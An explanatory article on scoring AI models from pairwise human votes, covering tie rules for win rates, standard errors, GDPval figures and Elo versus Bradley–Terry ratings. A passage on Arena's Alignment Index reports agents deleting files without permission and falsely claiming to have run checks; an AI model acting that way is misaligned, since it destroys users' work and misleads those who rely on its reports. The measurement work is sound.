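Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on real film ratings. They treated the difference between a user's ratings of two films as a graded comparison, used 70% of the comparisons to predict which film people preferred, and checked the predictions against the rest. The predictions were more accurate when they used only which film each user rated higher, and not by how much. But the predictions were also checked only against which film users rated higher, so the test couldn't detect a film that slightly fewer people preferred, but preferred much more strongly.

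Another way to get strengths is to have judges score each output separately and then subtract. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested scoring against direct comparison on seven tasks with 100 online workers each. Some workers compared pairs, for example by saying which of two circles was larger. Others gave each item a number, and the researchers converted those numbers into comparisons. Direct comparison had the lower error rate on all seven tasks, though for two tasks without a correct answer "error" meant disagreement between workers. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers. Comparing was also faster, with a median time on the distance task of 84 seconds, against 305 for giving numbers.

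In principle, two scores contain everything a comparison does and more. But these results suggest that people don't compare things by scoring each one in their heads, so asking for scores introduces errors that a direct comparison avoids. Even so, a comparison yields only one bit, and Shah and colleagues proved that comparing gives better estimates only if its noise is low enough. Their bounds guarantee this advantage only when the typical error in a comparison is less than about a ninth of the typical error in a score, though comparing may well be better even when its error is well above that level. They recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

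### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Graded comparisons are a compromise in which the judge still sees both outputs together but can say "slightly better" or "much better", as in NVIDIA's rating tool. If one judge strongly prefers A and another slightly prefers B, a simple vote count is tied, but including the strength of each preference puts A ahead.

Grades put strengths in order without measuring them, so whoever analyses the votes must decide how many "slightly better" votes equal one "much better". In the clinic example, if "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 2, A, the dangerous model, still wins by 9 − 2 = 7. B wins only if "much better" counts more than nine times as much as "slightly better". No single weight will be right, because the top grade covers everything from a missing paragraph to a potentially fatal error.

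Grades are more useful for measuring ordinary differences in quality than for catching rare, serious failures. It makes sense to report the win rate alongside the average graded score and, when the two disagree, to read the prompts behind any "much better" losses. If dangerous answers are a concern, judges can flag them separately so that small wins on other prompts don't cancel them out.

### Whether either output was any good

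The vote would have been the same whether the answer that beat "#NAME?" was excellent or barely adequate. Two coding models can split the votes 60:40 whether both fail most of the time or both almost always work. Arena's "both bad" button records some of the failures, but a vote for A can still mean either that A was good or that it was less bad than B.

Asking judges how strongly they prefer one answer doesn't show how good either answer is, because the strength measures only the difference between the two. If both answers improved equally, the strength would stay the same. This is harmless when the aim is to pick the best available model, since the same improvement applies to every candidate. But a developer deciding whether any candidate is good enough to release needs judges to assess each output on its own, for instance by saying whether it solved the problem.

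### Mistakes the voter can't check

Suppose a user asks for a court case that supports her argument. One model cites a real case that is only loosely relevant, and the other cites a perfect case that doesn't exist. Unless she looks them up, she will probably vote for the invented one.

In July 2026, Arena published an audit of how often models make false claims in its battles. It extracted more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. In ordinary text battles, 87% of the claims were true, and replies averaged five claims. If errors were independent, about half of replies with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Claims about law and government were the least reliable.

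Models that people preferred were only slightly more likely to be accurate. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply when Arena gave accuracy more weight, while models from OpenAI rose or held steady. Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that accuracy doesn't get 100% of the weight because a model could then avoid every error by making no claims.

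This ranking does use strengths, since a larger gap in accuracy counts as a stronger win. But it averages over the claims in each reply, so a dangerous dose among ten claims lowers the score no more than a wrong date would. It also covers only claims that agents can check on the web, so it misses a model's false report of having run a test.

### Scoring what happens in real sessions

False claims about what work was done matter most for agents, which edit files and run commands. Their sessions can run to hundreds of turns, too long for anyone to compare two side by side. In June 2026, Arena added an agent leaderboard that doesn't use pairwise votes. Arena gives each user a single agent, picks its main model at random, and tracks what happens. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of users and tasks, so Arena can attribute differences in average results to the models.

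As of 18 November, Arena (2026) combined four signals with equal weight:

- **Task completion:** how often users confirm that a task is done.
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether users say more positive or negative things about the work.
- **Steerability:** how well the model follows the user's wishes, with repeated corrections counting against it more than a single one.
- **Bash reliability:** how rarely the model causes errors when it runs commands.

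Task completion is a closer measure of absolute quality than a vote, because the user judges whether the work is finished rather than whether it is better than another model's. Many users would never see command errors.

These signals also leave things out, and Arena had to redefine two of them in autumn 2026. Steerability originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got things right the first time earned nothing. The command signal at first measured how quickly a model recovered from errors and likewise gave no credit for avoiding them.

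The choice of signals also affects which model leads. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on programming work, Claude Fable 5.2 led on 22 November with 1,487 points, 158 ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. On task completion alone, Sonnet was 8 points ahead of Fable. Fable's overall lead therefore came entirely from the other signals, and a reader who cares only about finished tasks might choose Sonnet.

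Users judge each task on its own, but the leaderboard compares each model with the average model. In August, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 with a "net improvement" of 12.19%, but readers can't tell from that figure what share of its tasks succeeded. Severity is also missing, since a task that ends with deleted files and one that ends with a badly formatted table can each count as one failure.

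In October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index for some of the more serious faults. It tracks how often agents act without permission, attribute things to users despite contrary evidence, or falsely claim to have finished work. Across 90,000 sessions with 27 models, Arena found agents that deleted files without permission and agents that falsely claimed to have run checks. A user who believed such a claim could have marked the task as complete, which would have raised the model's score on the main leaderboard.

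## Computing a win rate when some votes are ties

When some votes are ties, the four common ways to calculate a win rate can give results that differ by 25 percentage points on the same votes. Switching between some of them can also change the order of two models.

### Four ways to count the same votes

Suppose model A is compared with model B 1,000 times and wins 420, loses 330 and ties 250. In the formulas below, W, L and T are the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and N is the total. The last column shows what each model would score if the two had the same number of wins and still tied 250 times.

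| Rule | Formula | A | B | Even match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over all votes | W / N | 42% | 33% | 37.5% |
| Wins over decisive votes | W / (W + L) | 56% | 44% | 50% |
| Wins plus half the ties | (W + T/2) / N | 54.5% | 45.5% | 50% |
| Wins or ties | (W + T) / N | 67% | 58% | 62.5% |

All four rules put A ahead of B, as they always do in a head-to-head comparison where A wins more often than it loses. But evenly matched models score 50% under only two of the rules. If t is the tie rate, they each score (1 − t)/2 when only wins count and (1 + t)/2 when ties count as wins. A reader who sees that B "matches or beats" A 58% of the time could easily take B for the better model, although B lost more comparisons than it won.

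The rules give a tie different values. A tie counts as nothing if only wins are counted, and as a full win if wins and ties are counted together. Fechner's rule counts it as half a win. Dropping ties gives the same percentage as dividing them in proportion to the decisive votes. In the example, A would get 56% of the 250 ties, or 140, for a total of 560 wins out of 1,000.

Dropping ties also makes a lead look bigger, as in the example of skipped votes on Arena. The preference margin, δ, is the distance of a win rate from 50%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) drops ties and calculates δ from decisive votes, which gives 6 points here. Counting ties as half-wins gives 4.5 points, because it multiplies the decisive margin by 1 − t. The difference is small at a 25% tie rate, but a model with 60 wins, 40 losses and 900 ties has a win rate of 60% on decisive votes and 51% with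 ties as half-wins.

### When the rule changes the order

Developers often test several models against one shared baseline and compare the win rates. Suppose model X gets 45 wins, 5 ties and 50 losses against the baseline, and model Y gets 30 wins, 45 ties and 25 losses.

| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wins over all votes | **45%** | 30% |
| Wins over decisive votes | 47.4% | **54.5%** |
| Wins plus half the ties | 47.5% | **52.5%** |
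| Wins or ties | 50% | **75%** |

X leads on wins alone, and Y leads under the other three rules. If a tie counts as v wins, X scores 45 + 5v and Y scores 30 + 45v, so Y leads whenever v is more than 0.375.

The right value for v depends on how the result will be used. A company that wants to replace the baseline with a cheaper model cares mainly about how often users would be worse off, which is 25% of the time with Y and 50% with X. A company that will run the new model alongside the baseline and let an editor pick the better answer gains only when the new model wins, so it should prefer X.

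The two rules that give evenly matched models a win rate of 50% can also rank models differently. A model with 60 wins, 40 losses and 900 ties has a win rate of 60% if ties are excluded and 51% if they count as half a win. A model with 550 wins and 450 losses has a win rate of 55% under both rules, so it ranks lower under the first rule and higher under the second. A win rate that excludes ties should therefore be reported with the tie rate.

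### Translation contests that rewarded ties

Long before chatbot leaderboards, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) ran a yearly public competition. Annotators saw a sentence, a human reference translation and the outputs of five systems, and ranked the five outputs, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons. A system's official score was the share of its comparisons in which it was "better than or equal to" its opponent, which is the wins-or-ties rule.

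Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, reanalysed the 2010 results for English to Czech. The relative order of two systems, CU-Bojar and the commercial PC-Trans, depended on whether ties counted. The first two columns below are the published scores, and the other two are calculated from them.

| System | Wins or ties | Wins over all votes | Wins over decisive votes | Wins plus half the ties |
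|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-Bojar | 65.6% | 45.0% | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| PC-Trans | 62.1% | 49.4% | 56.6% | 55.8% |

CU-Bojar tied in 20.6% of its comparisons and PC-Trans in only 12.7%. Under the two rules that neither reward nor penalize ties, the systems differ by half a point, which is well within chance for about 1,500 comparisons each. Both published orders therefore came from how ties were treated.

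Bojar and colleagues think PC-Trans tied less because its developers had tuned it by hand over many years, using resources unlike anyone else's, so its translations looked different from its rivals'. Systems built in similar ways produce similar translations and tie more with each other. This gives contest entrants a strange incentive to submit several near-copies of a system, which could raise every copy's wins-or-ties score. In preliminary results for 2011, four similar systems beat a fifth on wins or ties but lost to it on wins alone. Bojar and colleagues recommended dividing wins by the number of decisive votes instead.

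The official description, "better than or equal to any other system", was also ambiguous. It could mean that a system earned credit for each opponent it matched or beat, or only when it matched or beat all four others in the ranking. Bojar and colleagues had to ask the organisers which they meant.

### GDPval and the professionals

GDPval is OpenAI's test of whether AI models can do the work of professionals, such as preparing a sales presentation or a spreadsheet. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and each is based on real work by someone in that occupation (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Other experts in the field compare the model's work with the human's, without being told which is which, and can call a tie. One comparison takes over an hour on average. The published results cover 220 of the tasks.

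The headline figure counts both wins and ties. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, so experts preferred the human's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons. This figure is easy to misreport. The first version of the paper said the model matched or beat the humans in "just over half the tasks", which Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected to "just under half". TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported 47.6% as how often the AI did better than an expert, which counted every tie as a win.

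OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives three figures for each model. The last two columns of this table follow from the first two.

| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | "No ties" | Wins plus half the ties | Wins over decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 67.1% | 69.8% |

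OpenAI cited the 70.9% rate of wins or ties when it called GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". The claim holds under every rule, since the model won 49.8% of comparisons and lost 29.1%. But with 21.1% ties, an even match would have scored about 60.6% on wins or ties, so the model was about 10 points above even, rather than the 21 points that a comparison with 50% would suggest. Pro's lead over Thinking also depends on the rule. It is 3 points on wins or ties and 10 points on clear wins.

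OpenAI doesn't define "no ties". Its figures don't match what dropping the ties would give, which is 63.1% for Thinking. They may come from asking graders to choose a winner. If so, Thinking won about 53% of the comparisons that had been ties, and Pro about 54%, so undecided experts would have split almost evenly.

For the 2026 models OpenAI's launch posts give only wins or ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April, lists these results:

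| Model | Wins or ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The other three rates can't be calculated without the number of ties. GPT-5.5's clear win rate would be 63.8% if it tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 70.8% if it tied as often as GPT-5.2 Pro. That range is wider than the gap between first and fifth place, so the top five could rank differently on clear wins. GPT-5.5 Pro, third here, could well be first, because GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking was 7 points larger on clear wins than on wins and ties combined.

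Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, shows a win-rate metric by default and offers wins plus ties in a menu. Anyone who compares a number from the default chart with one from an OpenAI launch post is probably mixing two different rules for counting ties.

Wins or ties is nevertheless a sensible measure for one of GDPval's purposes, estimating how much time a model could save. In the simplest scenario that Patwardhan and colleagues consider, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. A task takes an expert 404 minutes on average and a review takes 109. If w is the share of results that are good enough, and the model's own working time is negligible, the expected time is 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes. If w is 70.9%, the expected time is 227 minutes, a saving of 44%. If w is 49.8%, it is 312 minutes, a saving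 of 23%. The 44% estimate is closer to the truth, because an expert would have no reason to redo work as good as her own. The paper's appendix defines w as the share rated *better* than the human's work, but the 39.0% it uses for GPT-5 is close to the wins-or-ties figure of 38.8% and well above the 35.5% for clear wins.

### The standard error of a win rate

The method that gave the standard error of a lead also works for a win rate. Without ties, each vote scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the average score and the average squared score are both p, the win rate. The variance of one vote is p − p², or p(1 − p), and for n independent votes:

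standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a tie scores 0.5, its square is 0.25. With w and t for the shares of wins and ties, and m = w + t/2 for the win rate, the formula becomes:

standard error = √[(w + t/4 − m²) / n]

In the example with 420 wins, 330 losses and 250 ties, the standard error is √[(0.42 + 0.0625 − 0.297) / 1,000], or 1.36 percentage points. For wins divided by decisive votes, the first formula, with p = 0.56 and n = 750, gives 1.81 points.

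Dropping the ties raised A's margin over 50% from 4.5 points to 6, but it raised the standard error by nearly the same proportion. A is 3.3 standard errors above 50% either way, so the higher percentage isn't stronger evidence. The first formula also works for the rate of wins alone and the rate of wins or ties, using all 1,000 votes, and gives standard errors of 1.56 and 1.49 points. But neither rate should be tested against 50%, because two evenly matched models wouldn't score 50% on either when some votes are ties.

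Analysts make a mistake when they divide the ties between the models and then forget that those votes were ties. Market researchers have long made this mistake, and Baumgardner and Tatham warn against two versions of it.

| Treatment of the 250 ties | Win rate | Standard error | Standard errors above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 56% | 1.81 points | 3.3 |
| Scored as 0.5 each | 54.5% | 1.36 points | 3.3 |
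| Turned into 125 wins and 125 losses | 54.5% | 1.57 points | 2.9 |
| Turned into 140 wins and 110 losses | 56% | 1.57 points | 3.8 |

Splitting ties equally between wins and losses weakens the result as much as making undecided judges flip coins. Splitting them in proportion to the decisive votes is worse, because it adds 250 invented votes with the same split as the decisive ones. Baumgardner and Tatham call this "especially dangerous", since it can make two equally good products look different.

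### Votes that are not independent

These formulas assume that votes are independent, but votes on the same prompt usually aren't. If a prompt suits model A, most people who judge it will vote for A, so the tenth vote on that prompt adds much less information than a first vote on a new one.

For its main results, GDPval sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in all. If the professional who did a task had a bad day, all nine would lean towards the model. To see the effect, let ρ be the correlation between two votes on the same prompt, and let each prompt have k votes. The variance of their sum has k terms from the votes themselves and k(k − 1) terms from pairs of votes, each ρ times as large. Compared with independent votes, the variance of the win rate is larger by a factor of

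1 + (k − 1)ρ

If we take ρ = 0.3 for illustration, with k = 9, the factor is 3.4, and the 1,980 comparisons are equivalent to about 580 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would then widen from ±2.2 points to ±4.1. If votes on the same task always agreed, the comparisons would be equivalent to only 220 independent ones, and the interval would be ±6.6 points.

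Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between two human expert graders, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings put its work ahead of the human's. Extra graders help average out this disagreement, but they can't show how the model would do on different tasks.

Votes from the same person are correlated too. Someone who likes long answers or bullet points will bring that taste to every vote. Even a slight correlation has a large effect when a few people cast most of the votes. Anthropic's collection of 338,704 conversations came from 143 participants, about 2,370 each. If each conversation held one vote and votes by the same person had a correlation of only 0.01, the collection would carry as much information as roughly 14,000 independent votes, a reduction by a factor of about 25.

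The WMT contests had both problems, and their comparisons were also not all separate judgments. The 13,538 English–Czech comparisons came from only 1,395 rankings of five translations each. An annotator who ranks system A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C, so the comparison of A with C adds no separate judgment.

A simple correction is to calculate the win rate on each prompt first and treat those averages as the data. With 220 prompts and equal numbers of votes on each, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 220 averages divided by √220. Another is the bootstrap, which must redraw whole prompts at random many times and measure how much the result varies. For GDPval's agreement figures, Patwardhan and colleagues redrew the grades within each sample and kept the samples fixed, so their intervals reflect disagreement among graders but not the choice of tasks. If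 a few people cast many of the votes, the analyst should redraw people as well.

### A win rate depends on the opponent

A model may win 80% of its comparisons because it is excellent or because its opponents were weak. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, it reported that the model matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of GDPval comparisons, and that in 68.0% of comparisons raters preferred its presentations to those made by GPT-5.2. These results don't show whether GPT-5.2 is a tougher opponent than a professional, because the tasks differ and the tie rule may differ too.

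A fixed baseline is useful when people want to know how models compare with it. GDPval's figures give some indication of how AI work compares with human work, which no comparison among models can do. The figures also stay comparable over time, as long as the tasks, graders and human work stay the same. But a fixed baseline stops separating models once they all beat it almost every time. Two models that win 97% and 98% of the time against the same opponent differ by one point, though the second loses a third less often. Patwardhan and colleagues note that they could replace the human work with stronger models' work as a baseline, but the new percentages wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

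A model's average win rate over many opponents depends on which opponents it meets and how often. Suppose a model beats a strong rival 40% of the time and a weak one 90%. If it meets both equally often, its average is 65%. If four in five of its comparisons are with the weak rival, its average is 80%. WMT counted the human reference translation as an opponent. In the English–Czech contest, the reference won or tied 95.9% of its comparisons, which pulled down every system's average. These averages are comparable only when all models meet the same opponents in the same proportions. Ratings are meant to remove that condition by accounting for each opponent's strength.

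Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models blindly with each other on the GDPval tasks and rates them on the Elo scale, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, and its 266-point lead over DeepSeek's model corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 82%. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored 82% on OpenAI's version of the test, but that was the share of comparisons with human professionals that it won or tied. Opus 5.5's rating is based only on comparisons with other models, so it can't be used to tell whether the model's work is better than a professional's.

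### What a report has to state

Publishing the number of wins, losses and ties is most useful, because readers can then apply any rule. Two of the four percentages are usually enough to recover the rest, as with GPT-5.2. A single percentage is of little use if the report doesn't say how it counted ties. OpenAI's 68.0% for presentations could mean that GPT-5.4 lost 32% of the comparisons, or that it lost far fewer and the rest were ties. The announcement also doesn't give the number of prompts or raters. With 100 independent votes and no ties, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±9 points, and with 1,000 it would be about ±3.

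If voters can answer "both bad", a report should count those answers separately from other ties. Suppose that 120 of the 250 ties in the main example were "both bad". Under the wins-or-ties rule, A would get credit for 120 prompts on which the voter rejected its answer. Counting only the other 130 ties lowers A's rate from 67% to 55%.

The reader also needs to know who or what the opponent was, and, if there were several, how often the model met each one. The number of votes should come with the number of different prompts and judges, and the confidence interval should allow for repeated votes on the same prompt and by the same person. All of this fits in a few sentences:

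> Model A won 420 of 1,000 comparisons with model B, lost 330 and tied 250, including 120 votes of "both bad". Its win rate was 54.5%, counting each tie as half a win (95% confidence interval 51.1% to 57.9%, allowing for repeated votes on the same prompt). Each vote came from a different person, and each of the 250 customer-service prompts received four votes.

The interval in this example assumes a correlation of 0.2 between votes on the same prompt. If all 1,000 votes were independent, the interval would be 51.8% to 57.2%.

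## Turning votes into ratings: Elo updates and the Bradley–Terry model

Ranking models by win rate can put a weaker model first, because a win rate depends on the opponents. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. A fourth model, D, has met only C and wins 65 of 100. D has the highest win rate, but C is the weakest of the four models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a win rate of 69%. D's rate against C is only 65%, so A is probably the better model.

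The problem disappears when pairings are balanced. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) proved in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that if every pair of models is equally likely to meet, Bradley–Terry ratings give the same order as average win rates once there are enough votes. Public leaderboards rarely pair models that evenly. In its first week, *Chatbot Arena* favoured pairings expected to be strong, then switched to random ones, and added one of its nine models near the end.

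### The Elo update

Elo's rule handles votes one at a time. Every model starts with the same rating, and before each vote the two ratings give an expected score for A:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the logistic curve again, on the Elo scale. After the vote, A's rating changes by the difference between what happened and what the ratings predicted:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

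S_A is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 for a tie. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The analyst chooses the constant K, which caps how far one vote can move a rating.

Suppose A and B both start at 1,500 and K is 32. A wins the first vote, so it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points, and the ratings become 1,516 and 1,484. A's expected score for the second vote is therefore 0.546. B wins that vote, so A loses 32 × 0.546 = 17.5 points. The ratings end at about 1,498.5 for A and 1,501.5 for B.

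Each model has won once, but B leads by 3 points because it won last. If the votes had arrived in the other order, A would lead. Favoring recent results makes sense in chess, because a player's recent games are better evidence of current form. A language model with fixed weights does not change, so the order of the votes is irrelevant to its quality.

### What K trades off

A large K lets a new model reach its proper place quickly, but it also lets a few lucky votes move the ratings a long way. Suppose two equally good models are compared repeatedly. Each vote moves the gap between their ratings up or down by about K points. The leader loses more from a defeat than it gains from a win, so on average each vote also removes a fraction K/347 of the gap. The two effects balance when the gap has a standard deviation of about √(174 × K) points.

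| K | Typical false gap between equal models | Win rate that gap implies | Votes needed to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 points | 51.9% | 240 |
| 4 | 26 points | 53.8% | 60 |
| 16 | 53 points | 57.5% | 15 |
| 32 | 75 points | 60.6% | 7 |

With Elo's K-factor set to 32, two identical models will typically get ratings 75 points apart, more than twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard. Collecting more votes doesn't narrow this gap, because each new vote reduces the influence of earlier ones. After 24 more votes, a vote has a tenth of the influence it started with.

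Chess organisations commonly set K at 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players. In AI evaluation, *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), which ranks models separately for each user, sets K at 32, while *MedArena* (2026), which ranks them by clinicians' preferences, uses 4. Each also fits a Bradley–Terry model to the same votes it uses for Elo.

### Deriving the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model starts from the chain of odds in the first example. Give every model a positive strength π, and let the odds that model i beats model j be π_i / π_j. Turning the odds into a probability gives:

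P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Writing each strength as π = e^s turns this into the logistic formula for the score difference s_i − s_j.

To find the strengths, the analyst asks which values would make the observed votes most probable. Let w_ij be the number of times i beat j. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole set, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the individual votes:

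L = product over all i and j of [π_i / (π_i + π_j)]^(w_ij)

If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B and loses 40, the likelihood is p^60 × (1 − p)^40, where p is A's chance of winning a vote. The likelihood is highest at p = 0.6, which corresponds to a rating gap of 70 points. Those votes are 7.5 times as probable with a 70-point gap as with no gap, and 1.4 times as probable as with a 100-point gap.

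With many models, the usual method is to take the logarithm of L, differentiate it with respect to each score and set the result to zero. For each model i this leaves one condition, in which n_ij is the number of votes between i and j:

number of wins by i = sum over opponents j of n_ij × P(i beats j)

In the best fit, therefore, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins. This condition depends only on totals, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

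### Fitting three models by hand

When there are many models, we can find the strengths with a simple loop, because no formula gives them directly. The version below comes from *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022).

1. Set every strength to 1.
2. Take the models in turn. For model i, add up π_j / (π_i + π_j) over all its wins and 1 / (π_i + π_j) over all its losses, where j is the opponent. The first total divided by the second is i's new strength.
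3. Repeat step 2, always using the latest strengths, until they stop changing.
4. Divide all the strengths by their geometric mean, so that a strength of 1 means average.
5. Convert each strength to points with 400 × log₁₀ π, and add a constant such as 1,500.

Newman proved that this loop reaches the same answer as the loop Zermelo published in 1929, and found that it was over a hundred times faster in some cases.

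This example uses A, B and C from the first example and leaves out D. A has 60 wins and 40 losses, all against B. With every strength at 1, A's first total is 60 × ½ = 30 and its second is 40 × ½ = 20, so its new strength is 30/20 = 1.5. The same step gives 1.227 for B and 0.818 for C. On the second pass A rises to 1.841 while B and C stay the same, and further passes change nothing. Dividing by the geometric mean gives strengths of 1.5, 1 and 0.667, or ratings of 1,570, 1,500 and 1,430. Before rounding, A's lead over C is 141 points, so A would be expected to beat C 69% of the time, although the two have never been compared directly.

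The fit is exact because two gaps only have to match two results. Suppose A and C also meet 100 times, and A wins only 60. No three scores can produce 60% in all three pairs, because a 60% win rate requires a gap of about 70 points, and two such gaps put A about 141 points above C. The best fit shrinks each neighbouring gap to 47 points. It predicts 56.7% for A against B and 63.3% for A against C. Each prediction is about 3 percentage points off, but A's expected total still matches its actual 120 wins.

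Tang and colleagues point out that an Elo update is one step of gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce an error measure) on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, using a single vote, with K setting the length of the step. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the ratings settle close to the Bradley–Terry solution. With a constant K they never settle, which Arena has called both the benefit and the drawback of online scores.

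### What a gap in points means

| Rating gap | Win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 99.0% |

For small Elo gaps, dividing the gap by 7 gives about how many percentage points the higher-rated model's win rate is above 50%. If a launch announcement reports a 20-point lead over another model, the new model therefore wins about 53 of every 100 votes between the two, ignoring ties.

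Only differences between ratings have meaning, so the votes can't determine the overall level and the analyst has to set it with an anchor. One option is to make the average rating 1,500. Another is to give one model a permanent rating, as Artificial Analysis does with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The anchor can change a model's rating even when the model hasn't changed. Removing C from the three-model board while keeping the average at 1,500 lowers A from 1,570 to 1,535 and B from 1,500 to 1,465, but the gap between them is still 70. For the same reason, a rating of 1,550 on one leaderboard can't be compared with a rating of 1,550 on another.

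Scores in natural log-odds have to be multiplied by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, to reach the Elo scale, as in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026). Arena describes its conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which gives the Elo scale only if the scores are base-10 logarithms. Applying that conversion to natural logarithms would turn a 60:40 result into a gap of 162 points instead of 70.

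### When no finite rating exists

Suppose a new model wins all 20 of its votes against an average opponent. If its true odds of winning each vote were 10 to 1, the probability of this record would be 15%. At 100 to 1 it would be 82%, and at 1,000 to 1 it would be 98%. A higher rating always fits the record better, so the best-fitting rating is infinite. Elo updates would still give a finite rating, but only because the number of votes is finite, and further wins would keep raising it.

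The same thing can happen to whole groups of models. If the newer models have won every vote against the older ones, the gap between the groups grows without limit. If the groups have never been compared, the gap could be anything. Newman's general condition is that a chain of wins must lead from every model to every other.

The usual remedy is to add a little information that isn't in the votes. Newman assumes beforehand that a model's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving every model one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. The unbeaten model then has 21 wins and 1 loss, which puts it 529 points above average. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* instead subtracts a small penalty from the log-likelihood, equal to 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores. With the opponent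 held at average, that penalty would put the same model about 911 points above average.

The rating of an unbeaten model thus depends mostly on the analyst's choice of remedy. When a model has thousands of mixed results, either remedy barely changes its rating. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and a perfect record over that many votes is very unlikely.

### How Chatbot Arena left Elo and kept the name

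*Chatbot Arena* launched with ratings computed by Elo updates from about 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B ranked first of nine models at 1,169, and StableLM ranked last at 858. The founders wanted a method that could handle many models, place a new one after relatively few votes and produce a single ranking. Elo seemed to meet all three requirements, and Anthropic had already used it in a paper on language models.

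The ratings were unstable. The team tried to find a K that kept them steady but still let new models rise, then settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and calculating ratings for each, which gave stable scores. The team also used the spread across the shuffles as a confidence interval, but these intervals were too wide because they included noise from the Elo updates.

On 7 December 2023, after collecting more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, *Chatbot Arena* announced that it was switching from Elo updates to the Bradley–Terry model. It explained that, unlike a chess federation, it had the complete history of votes in one place and did not need a rule that players could apply after each game. It added that most language models stay the same, while chess players improve or decline. The new ratings were very close to the average of the shuffled Elo ratings and the order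 was almost identical, so the main gain was in the confidence intervals.

The assumption that models stay the same was weakest for models that companies host themselves, since a company can change one without notice. Arena therefore began to rate dated versions separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older one. Users may have preferred the older version, but Arena had retired it in the summer, so it had never been compared with the newer models, and the people voting may also have changed. Arena brought it back to collect direct comparisons, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

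The name "Elo" stayed in use after the method changed. The table in the December announcement was still headed "Arena Elo Rating", and a chart labeled the new method "MLE Elo", for maximum likelihood estimation. The name had some justification, since the two methods share a formula for win probabilities and a 400-point scale. Later, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect of testing many unreleased versions at "around +11 Elo". On today's leaderboards, "Elo" often means only the scale, so readers have to check whether the ratings came from sequential updates or from a fit to all the votes.

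### Arena-Rank and its weights

LMArena has published its current code as *Arena-Rank*, a Python package that takes a table with columns for model A, model B and the winner, fits a Bradley–Terry model and returns ratings with confidence intervals. It calculates the intervals from a formula instead of refitting the model to many resampled sets of votes. This change and a faster numerical library made it more than 30 times as fast as the code it replaced. An extended version of the model can include other features of a battle, such as the style of the replies.

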